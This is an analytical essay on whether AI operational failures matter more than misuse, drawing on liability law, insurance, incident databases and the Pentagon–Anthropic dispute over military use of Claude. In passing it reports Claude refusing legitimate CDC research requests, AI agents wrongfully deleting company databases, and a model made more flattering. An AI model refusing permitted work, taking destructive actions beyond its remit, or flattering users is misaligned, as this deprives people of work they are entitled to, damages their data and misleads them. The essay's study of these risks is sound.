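A user deciding whether a check is worth its cost may count only her own losses and ignore other people's. Suppose a council uses a model to calculate housing benefit, and 10% of the calculations are wrong. A check costs the council £4. An error costs the council £10 in later corrections and costs the claimant £200. Each check would save the council an average of £1, which is less than the check costs, so the council doesn't check. If it counted the claimant's loss too, each check would save £21. So even if the council knows the exact error rate, claimants lose an average of £20 per calculation.

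The people in Arkansas whose home care an algorithm miscalculated had no choice of software and no way to rely on it less. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the market gives such "strangers" little protection. A pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas poison customers, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the Exxon Valdez oil spill to $23.6 billion in the next, although changes in oil prices could have offset the effect of a modest boycott.

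The line between customers and strangers isn't always clear. In their survey of the theory, *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, Daughety and Reinganum (2010) credit this objection to Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) and give the example of a smoker's family, who breathe the smoke but didn't buy the cigarettes. An employee whose manager chose the coding agent is in a similar position.

The law can solve part of this problem by making users pay for the harm they cause. If the council had to compensate claimants in full, an error would cost it 210 and it would check every calculation. But some users couldn't afford to pay. Hay and Spier (2004), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study who should pay when a consumer harms someone else with a product. Daughety and Reinganum report Hay and Spier's result that, leaving aside legal costs, consumers take the right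 amount of care if the manufacturer pays whatever part of the harm exceeds the consumer's wealth.

Liability helps only victims who discover that a model harmed them and can bring a claim. The user's caution protects other victims only as far as the user's interests match theirs.

### Failures outside anyone's experience

Suppose 1,000 companies each give an agent 300 tasks a year. One task in ten contains an ordinary error that costs 5, and one in 10,000 ends with a wrongful deletion that costs 50,000. In an average year, ordinary errors cost the companies 150,000 in total and deletions cost 1.5 million. If the companies learned from experience to prevent every ordinary error for free, they would avoid only about 9% of the combined cost. About 97% of the companies would see no deletion in their own records that year.

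But people also learn from other people's disasters. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of Odwalla, whose juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after contaminated products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Most of the customers who stopped buying had presumably never bought a contaminated bottle. Similarly, a developer who read about PocketOS could restrict her agent's access and set up separate backups the same afternoon.

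This is a strong reply for dramatic failures, but Polinsky and Shavell expect consumers to react less to harm that is small, infrequent, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to a product, because they notice it less. The harm from a medical note that leaves out how long a symptom lasted could have several of these features. Even accurate publicity comes too late to protect the first victim, and publicity can also be wrong. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, but a government study later found the drivers at fault.

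### One fault shared by many users

When OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, the fault reached a great many users within days. Even if each user takes sensible precautions against their own losses, users as a group can still be at serious risk.

Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing 50,000 to a model failure. If the failures are independent, about 100 companies suffer one each year, and their total loss is close to 5 million. If all the companies use the same model and a single fault would hit them all at once, each year they have a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing 500 million in total. Each company faces the same risk in both cases, so each has the same reason to discount.

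The average loss is 5 million a year either way only if each company's loss doesn't depend on how many others are in trouble. Railway recovered PocketOS's database within a few days, but it would presumably have taken much longer to recover thousands. If the delay tripled each company's loss, the average would rise to 15 million a year. Checking one model's answers with another also helps less if both have the same fault. However, a developer can repair a shared fault for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering model.

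### Why an accurate average can favour the worse model

Users' caution might also reduce harm indirectly, by rewarding developers who make reliable models. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $25 chainsaw safety guard that prevents $100 of accident losses. Buyers who understand the risk will pay for the guard, so the manufacturer adds it without the threat of a lawsuit. Daughety and Reinganum describe an idealised market in which buyers can see how much care a manufacturer takes and know as much about the risk as it does. In that market, making the manufacturer pay for harm only adds legal costs.

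Buyers have a much harder time rewarding safety if they know only how risky AI models are on average. Suppose model A costs 10 to supply and causes expected losses of 6, while model B costs 13 and causes expected losses of 1. Competition keeps each model's price equal to its cost, and buyers bear the losses. The full price is the price plus the loss a buyer expects, so buyers who know each model's risk choose B, at a full price of 14 rather than 16. If they know only the average risk, they expect the same loss from both models and choose A because its price is lower.

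| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 13 |
| True expected loss | 6 | 1 |
| Full price to buyers who see each model's risk | 16 | 14 |
| Full price to buyers who apply the average loss of 3.5 to both | 13.5 | 16.5 |

Buyers who see each model's risk choose B. Those who know only the average choose A, which costs them 2 more in total and causes six times the losses. If the two models are equally common, 3.5 is the correct average, so these buyers haven't underestimated the risk of AI in general.

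Once everyone uses A, the average loss rises to 6. Buyers who notice this expect a loss of 6 from either model, so they compare 16 with 19 and choose A again. Adding the same expected loss to both models always leaves A 3 cheaper, so a better estimate of the average doesn't help. Until buyers can tell the two models apart, B's developer has no commercial reason to spend the extra 3 on reliability. Some users may also give up on AI. A user for whom a model is worth 15 would gain 1 from B, but if she expects losses of 6 from every model, she buys neither.

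The economist Michael Spence analysed this kind of mistake in 1977. According to Daughety and Reinganum's summary, he found that if consumers misjudge a product's safety, a competitive market without liability won't lead firms to take the right amount of care. Firms will take the right amount under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm even if it wasn't at fault. In the example, A's developer would then have to charge 16 to cover its compensation payments and B's developer 14, so buyers would choose B on price alone.

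Liability also adds legal costs. Polinsky and Shavell cite studies of American product cases in which the two sides together spent more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims received. If they spent exactly a dollar, the full cost would be 22 for A and 15 for B. Buyers would still choose B, but someone who valued B at 14.5 would not buy it, even though B costs only 14 to make and use.

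Market competition also matters. Polinsky and Rogerson's *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* considers buyers who underestimate their losses. A firm with market power already sells too little, and strict liability raises its price further. If its power is great enough, a negligence rule does better, because the firm then pays only when it has been careless. This is relevant to AI because only a few companies develop the most capable models. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* adds that courts may be biased against unfamiliar risks, which could discourage a new product that is safer overall. This might happen with a model that makes fewer mistakes than its predecessor, but stranger ones.

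Polinsky and Shavell doubt that liability adds much safety for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators already watch them closely. Lawsuits against makers of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 in 1985–1987, without any change in the vaccine's safety. In five case studies of vehicle defects, manufacturers acted mainly to protect their reputations and satisfy regulators. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that these pressures may be stronger for cars, light aircraft and vaccines than for the average product.

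Chatbots also get plenty of attention. The EBU found that Gemini's news answers had significant sourcing problems far more often than any rival's, which is the kind of information that would lead buyers to B. But a new release can make such a ranking obsolete, and a score for news answers is little help in predicting whether an agent will delete a database. Companies can try several models on their own work before choosing one, so they are probably closer than ordinary consumers to the informed buyers in the example.

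### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that anyone mentioned the deadline. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada then refused to refund the difference.

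In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told people. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

The tribunal didn't discuss any notice that the chatbot might be wrong, so the case doesn't settle whether a warning would have protected Air Canada. The airline relied on its contract terms but didn't submit them as evidence. A company that had clearly warned users and submitted its contract might do better, especially as the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

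To win, Moffatt also had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. The tribunal accepted this because Moffatt had no way to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. If people generally came to expect chatbots to be wrong, companies could argue that relying on them is unreasonable. Wider discounting might then leave customers with more of the remaining losses. But a court might well find that a company invites customers to rely on a chatbot by offering it to answer their questions. Compensation is also slow. Moffatt waited about fifteen months for a decision on less than C$700.

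### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European law is moving towards strict liability for software. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it now covers AI and other software, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The directive entered into force on December 8, 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law.

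Many EU member states have been slow to implement the directive. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third of them had published draft bills. The German government had adopted a draft bill in December 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters' *PLD Implementation Tracker*. A directive doesn't directly create duties between private parties, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person would still have to rely on existing national law.

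The EU's new product liability rules cover products put into circulation after December 8, 2026. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes changes that should help people who can't explain how a model went wrong. Claimants get access to evidence, and courts may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

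The directive won't cover many of the failures that users meet most often. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury (including psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt or the insurer's customer. PocketOS couldn't have used it either, because it is a company and used its data for business. Someone who took a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice would have a better case. But the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so courts will have to decide whether a false answer is a defect in the software or merely bad information.

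A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Developers may argue that nobody is entitled to expect an error-free model. The directive's preamble limits this defence by stating that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have started to separate AI failures from ordinary business risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A business whose insurer adopts them may have to buy separate cover or pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself.

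In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to sell that cover. Its policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot gives correct answers 95% of the time when the policy begins and later drops to 85%, the policy could cover losses from the decline, but the business would still bear the losses from the 5% of answers that were expected to be wrong.

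Shared faults are harder to insure than independent failures. If the 10,000 companies in the earlier example each paid a premium of 600, the insurer would collect 6 million a year. That would normally cover independent failures, which cost about 5 million, but not a shared fault that cost 500 million. Insurers therefore have good reason to cap or exclude such losses.

Insurance can also weaken users' caution. Polinsky and Shavell note that a fully insured consumer has no reason to consider a product's risk when she buys it. If her premium is the same whichever model she uses, she will choose A at 10 over B at 13. But if the insurer charges 6 to cover A and 1 to cover B, she will compare total prices of 16 and 14 and choose B, even if she knows nothing about either model's reliability. To set those premiums, the insurer has to measure each model's failures, and measure them again after each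 update.

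## Whether operational risk matters more than misuse

An insurer can measure a model's mistakes and charge for them. Governments and developers have a harder decision because they must divide limited money and attention between preventing mistakes and stopping deliberate misuse. Several writers think too little goes to preventing mistakes. Whether mistakes matter more than misuse depends on how often each causes harm and, even more, on how bad the rare disasters are.

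### Who gives operational failure priority

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examines weapons that would select and attack targets on their own. Scharre defines a failure as a loss of control in which a system stops behaving as its operator intended, and he measures the risk by how likely this is and how much damage follows. His definition of failure is close to that of an operational failure, except that he counts hacking among the causes. He argues that such weapons could do far more damage when they fail than weapons that wait for a person to approve each attack. He doesn't compare the risk of failure with the risk of misuse for either kind of weapon.

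He made a stronger claim in March 2026, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Claude. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he wrote that the dispute raised the question of what rules should govern AI in war, but he called how humans will keep control of such a war "a more fundamental question". He was ranking control above rules, but still not failures above misuse.

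In *AI Accidents*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) treat accidents as a concern alongside misuse, without ranking them higher. They accept that deliberate attacks and state discrimination using AI are real risks that deserve attention, and add that accidental disasters "are also an urgent concern".

Raji, Kumar and colleagues complained in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that debates about the ethics of AI often skip the question of whether a system works. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf and two colleagues at the AI Now Institute argued that worry about hypothetical AI-built chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and targeting. Of these writers, Khlaaf and her colleagues come closest to ranking misuse below operational risk. But their complaint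 is about where people direct their attention, and Khlaaf also worries that enemies could exploit the models.

Anyone who claims that operational risk matters more than misuse is going further than these writers and needs to support the claim with their own argument.

### Failures need no adversary

An operational failure requires only ordinary use, whereas misuse requires somebody who wants to do harm, has access to a capable enough model and can get past its safeguards. Arnold and Toner contrast AI with the space shuttle and nuclear power, which caused famous disasters although few people operated them. They expect AI to be everywhere, with far more opportunities to go wrong. If a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing each time someone uses a model, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million uses and is almost certain to appear in ten million.

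More opportunities for failure don't necessarily mean more damage, because most failures do little harm and users catch some of them. Attackers choose their targets and try to do as much harm as they can, whereas a malfunction would only happen in the most harmful place by chance. Misuse therefore probably has a heavier tail, meaning that more of its expected harm comes from rare, extreme events. According to CNAS, the Russian computer worm NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage in 2017 without modern AI. A biological attack could be much worse, because a pathogen can spread from person to person without further effort from the attacker.

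NotPetya, however, doesn't clearly support either side. Its makers aimed it at Ukraine, but it also damaged companies around the world. Stuxnet, an earlier worm aimed at Iranian centrifuges, reached computers in 150 countries, but it had safeguards that prevented collateral damage, and NotPetya did not. All of NotPetya's damage counts as deliberate because its makers meant to do harm. But if Russia didn't want the wider damage, much of the $10 billion in losses came from a weapon that its makers could not control. Some of the heaviest losses from misuse may therefore be partly due to engineering failures.

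### Small faults in tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known argument that ordinary faults can also cause disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will sooner or later have an accident in which several small faults combine. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways operators can't foresee. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are built into the system, not that they happen often.

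Arnold and Toner imagine a power company that uses AI to start and stop its generating stations according to predicted profits. While testing some software, an engineer elsewhere accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed that the AI reads. The data show far too much electricity on the grid, so the AI shuts down several large plants. Someone corrects the mistake within seconds, but by then the whole region has lost power. Neither the test nor the response to a surplus was unreasonable, and a slower system would have given somebody time to notice the mistake.

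Scharre's idea of "damage potential" helps explain why speed matters. It is the damage a failing system could do before a person can correct it. Suppose a launcher carries 16 missiles, can fire one every ten seconds, and has a fault that makes friendly aircraft look hostile. If an operator must approve each shot and recognises the mistake after the first, the launcher fires one missile. If the operator only watches and takes a minute to work out what is wrong, it fires about six. If nobody can intervene, it fires all 16, and a hundred launchers with the same fault could fire 1,600.

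Scharre concludes that militaries can reduce the risk of such accidents but never remove it. This is a good reason to keep people in control of dangerous systems, but we can't infer from it how often accidents will happen or whether they will do more harm than attacks. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and fast, yet have few serious accidents for the traffic they handle. Many uses of AI also aren't tightly coupled. The insurer's customer, for example, had time to read her contract before she cancelled her policy.

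Tight coupling helps attackers too. If an engineer can cause a blackout by accident with false data, a saboteur can do so on purpose. In another of Arnold and Toner's invented cases, insurgents steal the code of an air force's targeting system. They paint school buses with patterns that make the system mistake the buses for enemy vehicles, and hurried analysts order strikes. Perrow's theory is therefore a better argument for worrying about complex systems than for ranking accidents above misuse.

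### Whether safeguards against bad users help

A developer can train a model to refuse requests for weapons, check its customers' identities and close criminals' accounts. None of this would correct a false refund limit, so a company could spend heavily on safety and still leave its ordinary users exposed to such errors. The two problems largely need separate safeguards, but some safeguards work against both. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, monitors for harmful activity, and makes customers accept a usage policy. The training should reduce failures as well as misuse, and the policy also addresses reliability by ruling out uses for which Claude "is not ready".

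Safeguards against misuse can also cause operational failures by blocking legitimate users. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A request about a dangerous pathogen may look the same whether it comes from a public health scientist or a terrorist. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

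Another difference is that faults, unlike people, don't adapt to countermeasures. A swindler can reword a request the model refuses, but an error in the refund limit doesn't change to get around a developer's correction. People sometimes cite this difference as a reason to put misuse first, since misuse won't go away by itself. The difference could equally be a reason to spend money on faults, because each repair lasts longer. Repairs don't last forever, though, because a new model can bring new faults. Companies may also never replace an old model. Arnold and Toner point out that airlines and stock exchanges still rely on COBOL, a programming language from 1960.

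More capable models increase both risks, because they can help attackers more and because people trust them with more access and harder work. Many of Hoffmann's cases involved simple, single-purpose systems, which suggests that capability has not been a good guide to harm so far. But her evidence covers only past harm, so it can't show how much a much more capable model would add to the worst possible attack.

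### What incident records show

Records of AI incidents give mixed evidence on whether operational failures cause most of the harm. Hoffmann linked 89 of 200 randomly sampled entries in the AI Incident Database to AI failures, far more than to any other mechanism. Most of the incidents were unintentional. She classed 48 as deliberate, but couldn't tell whether someone had misused an existing model or built one to do harm. Some incidents had more than one mechanism, so these counts may overlap.

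MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify the whole incident database, and its results give less support to the claim that operational risk matters more than misuse. About half of the incidents were intentional. The largest category was "malicious actors", mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the second largest was system failures. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved was generating deepfake videos.

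The two results may not be far apart. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and Hoffmann treated doubtful cases as unintentional. The database also grew between the two counts. She reported more than 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and the numbering had reached 1,470 by the end of April 2026.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 109 incidents added to the database between February and April 2026 by type of harm. The table's last column gives a rough judgment of whether someone usually meant to do harm.

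| Type of incident | New entries | Usually deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Scams using synthetic media | 22 | Yes |
| Political misinformation and influence operations | 16 | Yes |
| Synthetic sexual abuse and harassment | 11 | Yes |
| Hacking, spam and other malicious automation | 5 | Yes |
| False citations and other unreliable documents | 10 | No |
| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or bad advice | 9 | No |
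| Vehicles, robots and clinical devices | 7 | No |
| Agents and workflow software | 7 | No |
| Privacy, identity and likeness | 12 | Mixed |
| Policing, public services and other institutions | 7 | Mixed |
| Gambling and profiling | 3 | Mixed |

By this count, 54 of the new entries were mostly deliberate misuse and 33 were mostly operational failures, which is evidence against the claim that failures matter more. Seven cases involved agents, including the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. Atherton noticed an increase in cases involving agents, but there were three times as many scams.

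### How reporting skews the counts

The scam count partly reflects where Atherton looked. During those three months he was searching news outlets and fact-checking services in Southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. Nine of the 22 scams come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and several date from 2023 or 2024. Many involved fake videos of well-known doctors selling creams and pills, the kind of thing fact-checkers write about. If he had searched court records or software companies' fault reports, he would presumably have found many more failures.

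Hoffmann cautions more generally that the database depends on journalism, so it contains too many incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate. She suspects that it therefore overrepresents deliberate misuse compared with the less dramatic harm that a working system can do in the wrong setting. Journalists are more likely to cover a fake video of Elton John that costs a man $20,000 than a wrong refund limit. People may also not know that a failure has harmed them, as with the home care calculations in Arkansas.

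But reporters also miss a lot of misuse. Fraud victims may be too embarrassed to come forward, and careful criminals won't reveal that AI wrote their letters. A single entry can also cover many victims of the same scam. Failures at well-known companies, by contrast, make embarrassing stories that rivals and lawyers readily publicize. The OECD's monitor counts incidents by month, but it also draws on news coverage, so a rise in its figures could mean more incidents or more articles about AI.

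If reporters covered one in 100 deliberate harms but only one in 10,000 failures, the 54 recorded deliberate cases would represent 5,400 real ones, and the 33 recorded failures would represent 330,000. If the rates were reversed, there would be 540,000 deliberate harms and 3,300 failures. Nobody knows the real rates, so the records can't establish which kind of harm is more common.

They are even less useful for comparing severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts and several language models classified the same ten incidents. The models labelled causes well, including whether someone had acted intentionally, so the tracker's estimate that half of the incidents were deliberate probably describes the database fairly. But the experts agreed only modestly on how severe the harm was, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect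 agreement. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that totals of "severe" incidents deserve little confidence.

### Comparing expected losses

The importance of a risk depends on both its frequency and its severity. Suppose people use a model a billion times a year, and one use in a million ends in a failure that costs $1,000. The expected loss from these 1,000 failures is $1 million a year. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone will use the model for an attack that costs $10 billion, the expected loss from misuse is $10 million a year, ten times as much.

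If one use in ten thousand goes wrong, the order reverses.

| Failure rate | Failures per year | Expected loss from failures | Expected loss from misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 million | 10 million |

The chance of a disastrous attack matters just as much. At one in a hundred, the expected loss from misuse would be 100 million, and at one in 100,000 it would be only 100,000. A developer can estimate the failure rate by testing the model many times, but it can't test how often terrorists will succeed. Years without a disaster are also weak evidence that misuse matters less. If the true chance is one in a thousand each year, there is a 98% chance that twenty years will pass without an attack. At the lowest failure rate in the table, incident records for those years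 could contain as many as 20,000 small failures and no catastrophe, even though misuse was the larger risk.

The example understates the case for the priority claim because it treats every failure as small. If there were also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accidental disaster costing 10 billion, failures would have the larger expected loss in every row of the table. Perrow and Scharre give reasons to think such accidents are possible, but they don't estimate the probability. Ranking failures first because of a possible catastrophic accident therefore takes as much guesswork as ranking misuse first because of a possible catastrophic attack.

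Users' caution also affects the comparison. In the last row, failures cost 100 million. If users caught nine in ten of them in time, the loss would fall to 10 million, the same as for misuse. So the more users already discount for failures, the weaker the case for giving failures priority. But over a billion uses, checks costing 0.01 each would add 10 million. Discounting does little for the victims of misuse, because the person using the model isn't the one who needs protection.

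Even a correct ranking of the two risks wouldn't determine where to spend money. Suppose failures cost 100 million a year and misuse costs 10 million. If spending another million on testing prevented 1% of failures, it would save 1 million. If spending it on screening customers halved the risk of misuse, it would save 5 million, so the smaller risk should get the money. The same reasoning could favour testing if screening were already good and most of the remaining attackers used models that nobody can withdraw.

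### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Armed forces are a useful test of whether operational risk matters more than misuse, because they face enemies and use AI where mistakes can kill. They also complicate the definition of an operational failure, since someone does intend harm. A weapon that hits its lawful target has done what its users wanted, but hitting a school that its software mistook for a barracks is an operational failure.

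US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no vendor would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk.

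Reliability was central to Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, although most accounts treat its dispute with the Pentagon as an argument about who sets the rules. After an earlier court decision in the government's favour, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Its objection to surveillance was mainly about deliberate use, because it feared that AI would allow kinds of spying that existing law had not foreseen. But it also had an operational concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

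The Pentagon also made an argument about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department feared people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The department cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the CDC. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, similarly argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic was instead afraid that the model would act when it shouldn't.

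This fear of refusal seems weaker as an objection to Anthropic's two restrictions than to the model's own behaviour. The restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing in the government version of Claude, and it couldn't see directly how the Pentagon was using the model. The California court also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

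The courts have disagreed about the label. On August 27, 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a second designation under a different law by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court did not require any sign of bad intent. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory alter it through updates. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably grant it. Neither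 ruling settles how accurate Claude is at military work.

### Errors and deference in targeting

Several writers argue that accuracy and people's willingness to question the AI matter more than who sets the rules. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how the US military used Claude in its war with Iran. Within Maven, a targeting platform, Claude helped generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. US doctrine requires officers to positively identify each target, weigh the likely harm to civilians and get legal advice before a strike. Ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes per target for these checks.

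The latest public figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. In tests by an army corps, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are too old to describe the system in 2026, and analysts may catch a misidentified object before it leads to a strike on the wrong building. But the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether Maven has improved. The lack of newer figures is a problem even though Chaudhry, who points it out, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

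Human review is a weak safeguard if reviewers have too little time. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by the magazine +972 into Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that 10% of them, or 3,700 people, were marked in error, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person marked. The Israeli military disputes parts of the account. If it is accurate, the officers knew the average error rate but had too little time to find out which people the system had wrongly marked.

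Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* argues that the debate about autonomous weapons obscures a deeper danger to human judgment. It cites Wharton research in which people relied on a model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The warning is reasonable, but the people in such experiments were not officers deciding on air strikes. The article also quotes an Anthropic official whose main worry was that the company had not checked whether Claude could reliably compile lists of targets. That concern is about reliability, but a usage rule can address it by keeping the model away from work it hasn't been tested on.

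So people don't entirely have to choose between worrying about rules and worrying about reliability, but the Pentagon has made it harder to combine the two. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires it to end contracts with companies that limit how it uses their technology, and to deploy new models within about a month. Yet in May 2025 Hegseth had cut the staff of its independent testing office roughly in half. Kane and Chaudhry don't want companies to make military policy, but they think the government's claim to be the sole judge of proper use is weaker when it can't test the products itself.

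People can also easily blame AI for too much. A US strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a specific AI error. People made terrible targeting mistakes before they had language models, so the relevant measure is how many more or fewer they make with them.

### Whether commanders already distrust untested tools

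One reply is that soldiers already discount for unreliable equipment, since their own lives depend on it. Kane and Chaudhry partly agree, writing that operators refuse tools they don't trust and learn to bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has studied. If so, rushing a model into service might waste money without causing many deaths. CNAS adds that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and resistance to change are bigger obstacles to military AI than ethical policies are, so a bad model may spread more slowly than the Pentagon's deadlines suggest.

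The history of the Patriot air defence system partly supports this reply. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries were running largely automatically, and crews had come to trust them. According to CNAS, after the second aircraft was lost the US military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Commanders did discount for its failures, but only after the deaths, and only by giving up most of its protection. Scharre thinks this loss of trust was more damaging than the incidents.

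The same army can therefore defer to a system before a visible failure and distrust it afterward. In experiments with chatbots, people similarly relied heavily on a chatbot's advice until someone showed them its mistakes. Soldiers may be even slower to discover a targeting model's mistakes. A pilot whose missile misses finds out at once, but an analyst may never learn who was in a building that the model identified as a command post.

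Commanders may also use a model they distrust because they have no other way to find enough targets. A former senior official who worked on AI in combat told Defense One that the demand for targets grows as a conflict goes on and planners use up their original lists. To discount by the right amount, a commander would need recent error rates for the kind of target being considered and enough time to check the doubtful ones. Kane and Chaudhry propose that independent laboratories repeat the 2024 comparison with human analysts for each new version of a model, and measure how closely operators examine its suggestions at wartime speed. Commanders would then know, before approving the next strike, whether the model still gets four in ten objects wrong. If it now outperforms the analysts, the tests would show where commanders are wasting time on checks.
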